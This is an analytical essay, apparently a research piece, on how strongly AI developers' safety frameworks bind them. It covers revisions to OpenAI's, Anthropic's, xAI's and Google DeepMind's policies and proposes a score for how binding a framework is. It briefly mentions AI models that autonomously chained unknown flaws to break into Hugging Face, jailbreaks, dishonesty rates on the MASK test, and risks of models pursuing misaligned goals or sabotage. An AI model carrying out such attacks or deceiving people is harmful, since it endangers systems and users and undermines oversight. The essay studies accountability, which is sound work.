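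A model can reach Critical by being able to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but a break-in at one company is not enough to establish that. The other way is to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described models that worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws, which comes closer to meeting this second criterion. Whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was new are matters of judgement. OpenAI had a lot at stake in making that judgement, because under the framework it is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

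### Changing the test behind a threshold

Editing a threshold is a formal change, but a developer can also leave the threshold as it is and change the tests it uses to decide whether a model has reached it. OpenAI, for example, added the simulated networks to its cyber tests in April 2025, replaced some of its other hacking challenges that July, and has added network scenarios in several releases since.

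The GPT-5.3-Codex system card has results for 15 scenarios, four of them new. The table separates the older scenarios from the full set. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

| Scenarios counted | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 older ones | 9 (82%) | 8 (73%) | 10 (91%) |
| All 15 | 9 (60%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |

The two earlier models failed all four new scenarios, so their scores fell by about 20 points although the models had not changed. If the pass mark were 70 percent, both would have passed on the older set and failed on the full one. A model could also become more capable while its score went down.

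Nothing in the system card suggests that OpenAI revised the tests for this reason. Old tests stop being informative once every model passes them, and new scenarios can be more realistic. GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the threshold on the harder set. To compare the versions, outsiders would need the pass mark for each one and the results of at least one model on both. The system card gives those results but not the pass marks.

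### Missed deadlines and missing teams

A commitment with a date can lapse without anyone editing or reinterpreting it. Six of the sixteen companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025 were still missing from METR's list of published frameworks that December. Fewer than six may have missed the deadline, because a company could have published something that METR did not count. Deadlines are easy to code because a date leaves little to interpret.

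A rule can also lose the people who apply it, as the *Financial Times* reported of OpenAI's preparedness team. A company spokesperson denied this in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The team's former head has moved to work on self-improving AI systems.

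It is unclear whether the reorganisation changed the rule. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership decides, and neither account reports a change in those roles. But the teams that run the tests have a lot of influence over what reaches the group. Moving them closer to the engineers could make their work better informed or make them less willing to delay a colleague's release. A coder should record the reorganisation and look for its effects in later decisions, rather than count it as a breach.

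### Practice stricter than the text

Developers sometimes do more than their frameworks require. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards for that level.

OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model before deciding whether the model was Critical. OpenAI's written rule requires a halt only for models that reach that level, so if Astra was below it, OpenAI was stricter than its text. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

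If Astra had already reached Critical, the same decision might have been too lenient. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new security requirements. This partial pause would comply if those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, but not if they were an interim measure. News reports differed on whether OpenAI had determined that the model was Critical. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that it had, whereas Axios reported the same day only that the model "may have reached" the threshold.

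The company can end a strict practice without telling anyone, just as it can end a lenient one. A user who relied on OpenAI treating uncertain cases as High would have no clause to cite if OpenAI stopped doing so.

### Coding informal change

Most known cases became public because a watchdog complained or a company announced that it was being careful, so a collection of them will overrepresent disputes and good conduct. To avoid this, a researcher should start from the rule's text, identify what triggers each clause, such as a release, a large internal deployment or a date, and then list every time that trigger occurred, including the times nobody wrote about.

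For each occasion, the researcher would record what the company did, how it read the clause, and when it first published that reading. The date matters because a reading the company published before it had a model to release is less likely to have been chosen to suit the release.

Independent readers would then compare the practice with the text. They should first see only the clause and the facts, without the company's explanation or, as far as possible, its name. They would choose one of five answers: the practice was looser than the text, it matched the text, it was stricter than the text, the text does not settle the question, or there are too few facts to judge. Afterwards, they could read the company's explanation and say whether it changed their minds. At least two readers should code each occasion, and the researcher should report how often they agree, as Zhu did for formal revisions.

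The table applies this to five occasions from OpenAI's record. The judgements are provisional, and independent readers might disagree with them.

| Occasion | What the text requires | What OpenAI did | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, internal use | Misalignment safeguards at High | Required them only with long-range autonomy | Probably looser |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber level | Safeguards if the model reaches High | Applied them without proof | Stricter |
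| GPT-5.2-Codex, cyber level | Safeguards if the model reaches High | Found the model below High | Too few facts |
| Models that attacked Hugging Face | Halt at Critical | Did not answer Fortune's questions | Too few facts |
| Astra, August 2026 | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Paused some work before a finding | Too few facts |

One of the five was probably looser than the text. If all three unclear cases were looser too, the total would be four, so the share is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. That range doesn't account for selection bias, since these occasions are in the table because they attracted attention. A researcher should publish both ends of the range, because leaving out the unclear cases would give 50 percent based on only two occasions.

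Better coding would not narrow this range much, because only the companies hold the missing facts. OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex and withheld details that it said could help attackers. The misalignment clause applies to "large-scale" internal deployment, but outsiders cannot see how many copies of a model a company is running or what they are doing. They also cannot see whether the leadership rejected advice from the Safety Advisory Group, or who decided to pause work on Astra. Staff may not know either. A former OpenAI employee told a journalist in 2025 that it had been hard to tell, even from inside, what the company had promised and whether it had followed through.

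The hardest cases to find are those in which nobody applied the rule. If a company decides that a new model is too similar to the last one to need testing, it may never record that a clause could have applied. Outsiders can list the models a company releases, but not those it trains and uses only internally.

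## Whether a loosened framework shows learning or weak commitment

A developer that weakens a commitment may have learned that it did little for safety, or may simply have wanted to avoid the burden of keeping it. The new text can be identical in both cases, and so can its score. But the developer's next commitment may last longer if the change corrected a mistake, because it may be better designed. If the developer was avoiding a burden, the next commitment will probably last only until it becomes burdensome too.

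People have argued most about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's promise to pause.

### What happened to the pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy tied levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The table shows how its promise about what it would do if safeguards were missing changed, based on wording that GovAI and Mowshowitz reproduce.

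| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Allowance for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm | Lower safeguards if another developer is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause | Adopt the stronger safeguards only if others do, or with a clear lead |

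Anthropic widened its exception for competitors before it dropped the promise. Under version 1.0, the exception applied only if a rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, the rival only had to be about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without similar protections. GovAI concludes that all the old commitments were already conditional in principle. Mowshowitz replies that the old clause read like an emergency exit, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

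Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025, which mainly guard against theft of its models and their misuse for chemical and biological weapons. But it withdrew promises about later models. For example, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why it went ahead with them. Outside experts must review the report under certain conditions. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and grades publicly, but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to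 match any competitor that has demonstrably better protections at a similar cost. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's description of the revision fully announced only a third of the material changes.

### Karnofsky's case for the revision

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on release day, he accepts that the old policy easily gave the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and thinks a unilateral commitment to pause was never a good idea.

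He argues that a policy improves safety when it sets a target that a company can reach with effort. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Filtering out dangerous requests about weapons required work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes those teams would not have achieved as much without the policy.

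The later safety levels were different. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. RAND, a research institute, has described its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet such requirements in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity and policymakers to dismiss it as alarmism.

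In his view, the old requirements distorted safety work before they applied. Staff had to plan for targets they could not reach instead of making improvements they could finish. They also had an incentive to conclude that a model was below the threshold, because a finding that it was above would have been so burdensome. GovAI reports the same concern about incentives.

This is a good argument against asking a company to judge its own models when an unwelcome answer would stop its business. It is a less convincing argument against the pause, because Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's other objection would still apply. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that he could write them into a rule in advance. He also admits that giving a company the flexibility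 to do the right thing lets it do nothing.

GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They considered whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it and explained why. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred the third option because the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to loosen their own policies without publishing anything comparable. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals.

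### The case that others relied on a promise

Mowshowitz and several writers on the forum LessWrong mostly don't claim that Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment at any cost. Oliver Habryka, one of its harshest critics, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he argues that Anthropic benefited from a promise and should answer for breaking it.

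There is strong evidence that people took the policy as a promise. Mowshowitz quotes an online exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic for calling the policy vague, writing that its conditions for pausing "are very clear". Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they were later tempted to break it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy, believes the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation.

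Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, prefers version 3.0 but thinks that much of the original text and many statements by staff, including his own, made the commitments sound far firmer than they were. He considers this poor judgement.

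One can agree with Karnofsky that the revision was right and still agree with Habryka about what it revealed. The pause commitment was not very binding, because Anthropic removed it before it could force a costly pause. It is harder to say whether the commitments that replaced it will be any more binding.

### Four tests

An outsider cannot see a company's motives, but learning and erosion should leave somewhat different records.

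The first test is whether the company cites new evidence about the rule's effect on risk, since a company that has learned something can say what it learned. Evidence that the rule is expensive doesn't distinguish learning from weak commitment, because a company that only wanted to save money would have it too.

The second test is whether the company has tightened some rules as well as loosened others. If the original rules were honest guesses, experience should show that some were too strict and others too lax. A long series of loosenings more likely means that the company found the rules burdensome to follow, unless it made its first version deliberately overcautious.

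The third test is when the company loosened the rule. A company may discover a flaw in a rule at any time, but the pressure to escape the rule is greatest when it is about to apply.

The fourth test is whether the company replaces the commitment it removes with one that outsiders can check just as well. A company that still wants the same protection should be willing to promise it in another form.

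None of these tests is conclusive, and what a reader concludes from them depends on how much they trusted the company beforehand. As an invented example, suppose that 20 percent of honest corrections and 60 percent of self-serving ones come just before a rule would apply. Seeing that timing then triples the odds that a revision was self-serving. A reader who began at even odds ends at three to one against the company, while one who began at nine to one in its favour ends at three to one in its favour. This helps explain how Karnofsky and Habryka can look at the same dates and reach different conclusions. Multiplying the results of all four tests together would be a mistake because the tests overlap, since a rushed revision is also likely to cite little evidence and offer a poor replacement.

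The table gives provisional results for three changes that Anthropic made.

| Test | Version 3.0 | Version 2.2 footnote | AI research threshold, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence cited? | Yes, though much of it concerns cost | Not in the public notice | Partly |
| Changes in both directions? | Yes, but on different subjects | No | Yes |
| Just before the rule would apply? | Probably | Yes | Yes, for the February change |
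| Equally checkable replacement? | Partly | No | In principle |

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. This ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that crossing one of the old rule's thresholds would persuade governments to act, as Anthropic had hoped in 2023.

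Its other main reasons, slow progress in government and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, are mostly about the disadvantage of acting first. Karnofsky acknowledges that the disappointment with governments was not new either.

The test of direction gives no clear answer because Anthropic loosened what it must do if a model is dangerous but tightened what it must publish about its models. There is no obvious way to weigh a pause against a report, so readers could call the revision a net gain or a loss, depending on whether they care more about transparency or restraint.

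Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. In November 2026, 259 days after version 3.0 took effect, it determined that it had met a threshold much like one in the old policy. Both a company trying to avoid a pause and one that sincerely thought the pause harmful would have revised the policy beforehand. Karnofsky considered the change urgent and wished it had come sooner, and even Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing it in advance.

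According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, so it was probably not a sudden reaction to a particular model. But this also means Anthropic left its public promise in place for more than a year while staff were considering removing it.

The replacement is only partly as checkable as the original. A pause is easy to observe, at least for public releases, but the old promise was less precise than it looked because Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Some of the new goals are more specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported that it had met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost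 three months early, but it also chose the goal, made the comparison and judged the result.

### The version 2.2 footnote

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote that listed exceptions to the thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Anthropic was therefore no longer committed to stopping a skilled employee who decided to steal a model for personal reasons.

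The entry on Anthropic's policy page calls this a minor revision and refers readers to the changelog for details. It gives no evidence that such insiders are less dangerous than the company had thought, and it mentions no substitute protection. Nine months later, the Roadmap included a non-binding goal to monitor records of AI development for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

The footnote only loosened the policy, but six weeks earlier version 2.1 had added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The two revisions together look more balanced than the footnote alone, though the new threshold concerned future models and the loosening applied almost at once.

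The timing is the worst of the three cases. Anthropic had revised its policy three times in the 603 days up to and including this change, or about once every 200 days. If revisions came at random, the chance of one landing in the eight days before a particular release would be about

8 / 201 ≈ 4 percent.

Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but there is an innocent explanation. Staff who are about to comply with a rule for the first time will read it more closely and may find that it requires something nobody intended. Karnofsky recalls confusion inside Anthropic about what the ASL-3 security standard was for. A company that finds such a problem a week before release could still publish its reasoning and say how it will protect against the threats it has excluded. By these four tests, the footnote looks more like erosion than version 3.0 does, although it attracted much less attention.

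### The AI research threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

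On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold, but added that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and the commitment in version 3.0. The company cited the difficulty of making the judgement, but the timing looks bad. However, the commitment placed little extra burden on Anthropic, which had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 and had published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The timing test is more informative when keeping the rule would have been a heavy burden.

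The only remaining threshold was a model's ability to compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the speed at which models improve or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the first reading in version 3.1 and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

The choice soon mattered a great deal because of two METR findings from that autumn, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high. Even so, Anthropic would have found it hard to deny reaching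 a threshold based on productivity.

By version 3.4, which took effect in July, the threshold had become easier to meet in one way and harder in another. Anthropic could meet it if it expected a doubling, without waiting to observe one, which should make the warning come earlier. But it also had to be plausible that automation accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration. If Anthropic judges that either condition is unmet, it can conclude that it has not reached the threshold.

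A rate of progress is easier to check, in principle, than whether a model could replace a junior researcher, but the data are private and the measurement is rough. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the factor of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. At that rate, a year of work is 0.03 years of earlier progress, or about 11 days, short of the threshold. Nobody can measure progress that precisely, which supports Anthropic's complaint that fixed thresholds are ambiguous.

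METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outside review should bring such disagreements into the open, but readers could not check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

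### What Anthropic did when it met the threshold

Anthropic's policy still seems to be at version 3.4. In mid-November, Zinner found nothing on the policy page newer than the August Risk Report. But the company had begun to apply the policy in a new way.

In an amendment to its stock market prospectus on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 10 November it filed another amendment saying it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that the model had not met the threshold. Both can be true because the report concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish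 summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic announced on the eve of its flotation that it had activated part of the policy.

Meeting the threshold does not require a pause. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and assess its models' alignment systematically. It will report on its progress, subject to outside review.

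Karnofsky predicted that a company would assess its risks more honestly if the answer did not trigger unreasonable consequences. The November determination fits his prediction, because Anthropic could easily have waited to make it. The company had a recent estimate below two and a released model that it judged to be under the threshold. But critics would also expect an eroded framework to have a threshold with few consequences for crossing it. And the admission came in a prospectus, where misleading investors is illegal, so the company might have disclosed it under any policy.

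Anthropic's later decisions are better evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay for one model may not satisfy him, and it is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

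These delays make it less likely that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because it was unwilling to slow down at all. They are little evidence of how binding version 3.4 is, because that version did not require them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders therefore still depend on the judgement of the company's leaders.

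### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI presents its August 2026 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework as a tightening. The attack on Hugging Face gives it new evidence to cite.

OpenAI rewrote its framework after its finding about Astra, but the timing means little until we know whether the new version is looser or stricter. If it is looser, the timing is the same warning sign as Anthropic's footnote. If it is stricter, the timing counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company will have accepted tighter limits just as the rules began to matter.

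The company's description is not enough to show whether the framework became stricter or looser, since OpenAI also called its requirements "stronger" in version 2, which weakened or removed most of the original commitments. The first clause to compare is the halt at the Critical level. Replacing it with a duty to assess and report the risk would repeat the main change in Anthropic's version 3.0, even if the rest of the framework became longer and more detailed.

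## A worked score of how binding a framework is

A score of how strongly a framework binds a company would have to cover how hard the framework is to change, whether the company follows it when doing so is against its interests, and whether its commitments remain after revisions. The score below is an illustration. Its weights are arbitrary and nobody has tested it, so it can't be used to rank companies reliably.

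### Revisions per year

The amendment rate is the easiest part to calculate, because Zhu's collection gives the date of every published version. The table counts each company's labelled revisions from its first version up to 3 September 2026.

| Developer | First version | Revisions | Years | Revisions a year | Days since the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 8 | 2.96 | 2.7 | 57 |
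| xAI | February 2025 | 4 | 1.56 | 2.6 | 65 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.3 | 139 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 1 | 2.71 | 0.4 | 506 |

OpenAI's framework looks by far the most rigid of the four, but the counts are small. If revisions come at random, one revision in 2.71 years is compatible with a true rate from 0.01 to 2.1 a year, which includes Google DeepMind's rate. xAI's figure depends on counting its two drafts from February 2025. Without them, the count starts at its first final version, in August 2025, and xAI has made two revisions in 1.04 years, or 1.9 a year.

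These rates include the time since each company's last revision. Averaging only the gaps between published versions would leave that time out and make every framework look more flexible than it has been, especially those that have gone longest without a change. OpenAI's one completed gap lasted 484 days, which would give 0.75 revisions a year, double the rate in the table. Anthropic's rate would rise only from 2.7 to 2.9.

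Developers that have never revised their frameworks would be excluded. Zhu's collection has five of these: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA. All twelve developers together made 19 revisions over a combined 23.3 years, or 0.8 a year. Without those five, the rate is 1.3 a year.

A long period without revisions doesn't show that a text is secure, however. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI's framework had gone almost 16 months without a revision, so its amendment rate was zero. The next day OpenAI published version 2, which weakened or removed most of the original commitments.

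### How much each revision weakened

Zhu's figure of 75 percent is the share of *changed* commitments that developers weakened, removed or relocated. Dividing the number weakened, removed or relocated by the number of all commitments in the older version gives the chance that a revision changed a commitment in one of these ways. The table shows this chance for every revision by the four companies that Zhu traced.

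| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 of 73 | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 of 69 | 81% |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.1 | 4 of 60 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 33 | 52% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 39 | 15% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 of 41 | 73% |
| xAI, first to second draft | 1 of 42 | 2% |
| xAI, second draft to August 2025 | 17 of 42 | 40% |
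| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 of 43 | 2% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 of 48 | 50% |

OpenAI's framework no longer looks the most rigid, because its single revision weakened a larger share of commitments than any other revision except Anthropic's version 3.0.

This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a company that saves its changes for one big revision will look worse than one that makes the same changes in five steps. Multiplying the shares that came through each revision corrects for this. For Google DeepMind, the result is

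16/33 × 33/39 ≈ 0.41.

The same calculation gives 0.28 for xAI and 0.27 for OpenAI. It gives at most 0.06 for Anthropic, because Zhu did not trace five of its eight revisions and including them could only lower the figure. The method treats commitments that a company has already weakened as being as likely as others to be weakened later, which may not be true.

The four records also cover different lengths of time. If losses are spread evenly over the years, OpenAI kept 62 percent of its commitments a year, Google DeepMind 57 percent (counting from version 2.0, because Zhu did not trace its first revision), xAI 45 percent and Anthropic at most 39 percent. OpenAI again ranks first, but narrowly. It has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, and would have fallen behind Google DeepMind if the new version had appeared by 3 September and weakened more than about a fifth of the current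 commitments.

### The three components

The illustrative score has three components, each running from 0 to 1.

**Formal procedure** measures how hard the written rules make it to change the text. A scorer can answer four questions from the revision clause, each worth 0.25, with half credit for a weaker version of the same protection:

- Does a body above management have to approve a change before it takes effect?
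- Does anyone independent of the company have to consent?
- Is there a delay between publishing a change and applying it?
- Do models already in training stay under the old rules if the change loosens a threshold?

Anthropic gets 0.25 because its board has to approve amendments. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust adds nothing to the score, since the company only has to consult it. OpenAI gets 0.13, half credit on the first question, because its board can reverse changes to the Preparedness Framework but the changes don't need its approval. Equal weights are as crude here as in the scale La Porta and colleagues used for constitutions.

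**Fidelity** is the share of times a company did at least what its framework required, counting only the times when complying meant giving something up. The evidence comes from listing every time a clause applied and comparing what the company did with the clause's wording.

The score needs to account for how demanding each requirement is, or a company could score high by meeting easy deadlines. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a framework required that monitoring, keeping it running would be a real test of whether the framework binds the company.

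OpenAI's fidelity score is between 0.2 and 0.8, because three of the five occasions coded earlier had too few facts to judge. One of those three was the partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirms that Astra is the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This settles which rule applies to Astra, but not whether the partial pause satisfied it.

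**Survival** is the share of commitments that are at least as strong after revision as before, expressed per year so that old and new frameworks are comparable. The evidence comes from comparing the texts.

Survival and fidelity need separate scores because a company can improve one at the expense of the other. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished its latest round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic had also replaced a placeholder test of autonomy without amending the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an amendment was required.

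Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The company's practice now fits the text better because the requirement is looser. For example, a test completed three days after the old deadline would now comply.

A company could earn a perfect fidelity score by loosening each rule shortly before breaking it. A scorer can guard against this by comparing the company's actions to the text that was in force when it began training the model.

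### When the evidence is missing

A scorer should publish both ends of the range for fidelity, because dropping the unclear cases would let a company raise its score by withholding information about its failures.

Even reporting fidelity as a range can penalise honesty. Suppose two companies each face 20 costly occasions. One admits to four failures and reveals nothing else, so its fidelity is between 0 and 0.8. The other reveals nothing, so its fidelity is between 0 and 1. Comparing the top ends or the midpoints would favour the secretive company. The bottom ends are both 0, and either company could raise its own only by showing that it had complied. The bottom end is therefore the safer figure if companies have to be compared on fidelity.

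When scoring survival, a framework that has never changed should count as untested rather than as a perfect 1. If some of a company's revisions haven't been traced, the figure for the traced ones is an upper limit.

Here are the results for the two companies with the most evidence.

| Component | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Formal procedure | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Fidelity | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
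| Survival, per year | At most 0.39 | 0.62 |

Anthropic's fidelity score could fall anywhere in the range because its 2024 list contains only failures, and nobody can turn that list into a share without knowing how many requirements applied that year. Averaging the three components puts Anthropic between 0.08 and 0.55 and OpenAI between 0.31 and 0.51. OpenAI's range lies entirely inside Anthropic's, so the score doesn't show which framework is more binding.

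### Ways of combining the components

Better evidence would narrow those ranges, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the components. Two invented policies show how much that choice matters. Policy A has a strict amendment procedure and a fairly stable text, but the company often ignores it. Policy B scores in the middle on every component.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
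| Formal procedure | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fidelity | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Survival | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Mean** | **0.60** | **0.53** |
| **Product** | **0.13** | **0.15** |
| **Minimum** | **0.2** | **0.5** |

Policy A wins on the mean and loses on the other two.

The mean lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. That seems wrong here, since a promise that is very hard to repeal is worth little if the company doesn't keep it. The result also depends on the weights. If fidelity has more than 43 percent of the weight and the other two components share the rest equally, policy B scores higher on the mean as well.

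Because the components are multiplied, a low score on any one of them lowers the total. A company that never follows its policy scores zero, however well its board protects the text. But the ranking of these two policies could easily change. One more success in 25 occasions would raise policy A's fidelity from 0.20 to 0.24 and tie the two total scores.

The minimum is easy to explain and hard to inflate, because improving a strong component doesn't raise the score. It also discards most of the information. Policy A would score 0.2 whether its procedure scored 0.9 or 0.3. The lowest component will often be fidelity, so the whole score could depend on the component outsiders know least about.

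Someone who relies on a particular commitment needs the probability that it will still be in the text when it matters and that the company will then follow it. Survival multiplied by fidelity is closer to that probability, at 0.14 for policy A and 0.30 for policy B. The formal procedure affects the probability mostly through survival, so including it as a third factor counts it twice. The procedure score is most useful for a new framework that has no record of revisions.

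Even this calculation assumes that a company is as likely to follow a surviving commitment as any other. If companies tend to delete the commitments they find hardest to follow, fidelity will be higher among those that remain.

### When a profile is better

For most purposes, publishing the three components separately is better than combining them, because a reader who saw only the combined scores of 0.60 and 0.53 would not know that policies A and B need different remedies. A regulator could make policy B's text more secure by requiring a waiting period before amendments, but this would do little about policy A, where the problem is that nobody makes the company comply.

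A profile also separates solid evidence from uncertain evidence, a difference that a combined figure with two decimal places would hide. OpenAI's procedure score comes from a public clause, but the company's fidelity range covers 60 percent of the scale.

Sometimes a profile is enough to rank two policies. If one policy scores at least as well as the other on every component and better on at least one, it ranks at least as high under any sensible rule for combining the scores. A single number is needed when neither policy has that advantage and someone has to choose between them, such as a government agency deciding which company may supply it. The agency should choose the rule before it sees any scores, and publish the profile alongside the result.

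### Gaming the score

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluations, particularly if their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This is a reason to publish scores, but also to expect companies to look for easy ways to raise them.

The easiest way to score well is to write vaguely. A company that promises to "consider pausing as appropriate" can hardly break the promise and never needs to amend it, so it would score close to 1 on fidelity and survival. xAI's framework shows how a clause can become this vague. In December 2025, xAI set a measurable condition for deploying a model, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. The June 2026 version replaced this with acceptance criteria that include "a margin of security" but no number. A survival score would record the weakening once, and xAI could then keep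 the new wording forever, whatever rate its models reached on MASK.

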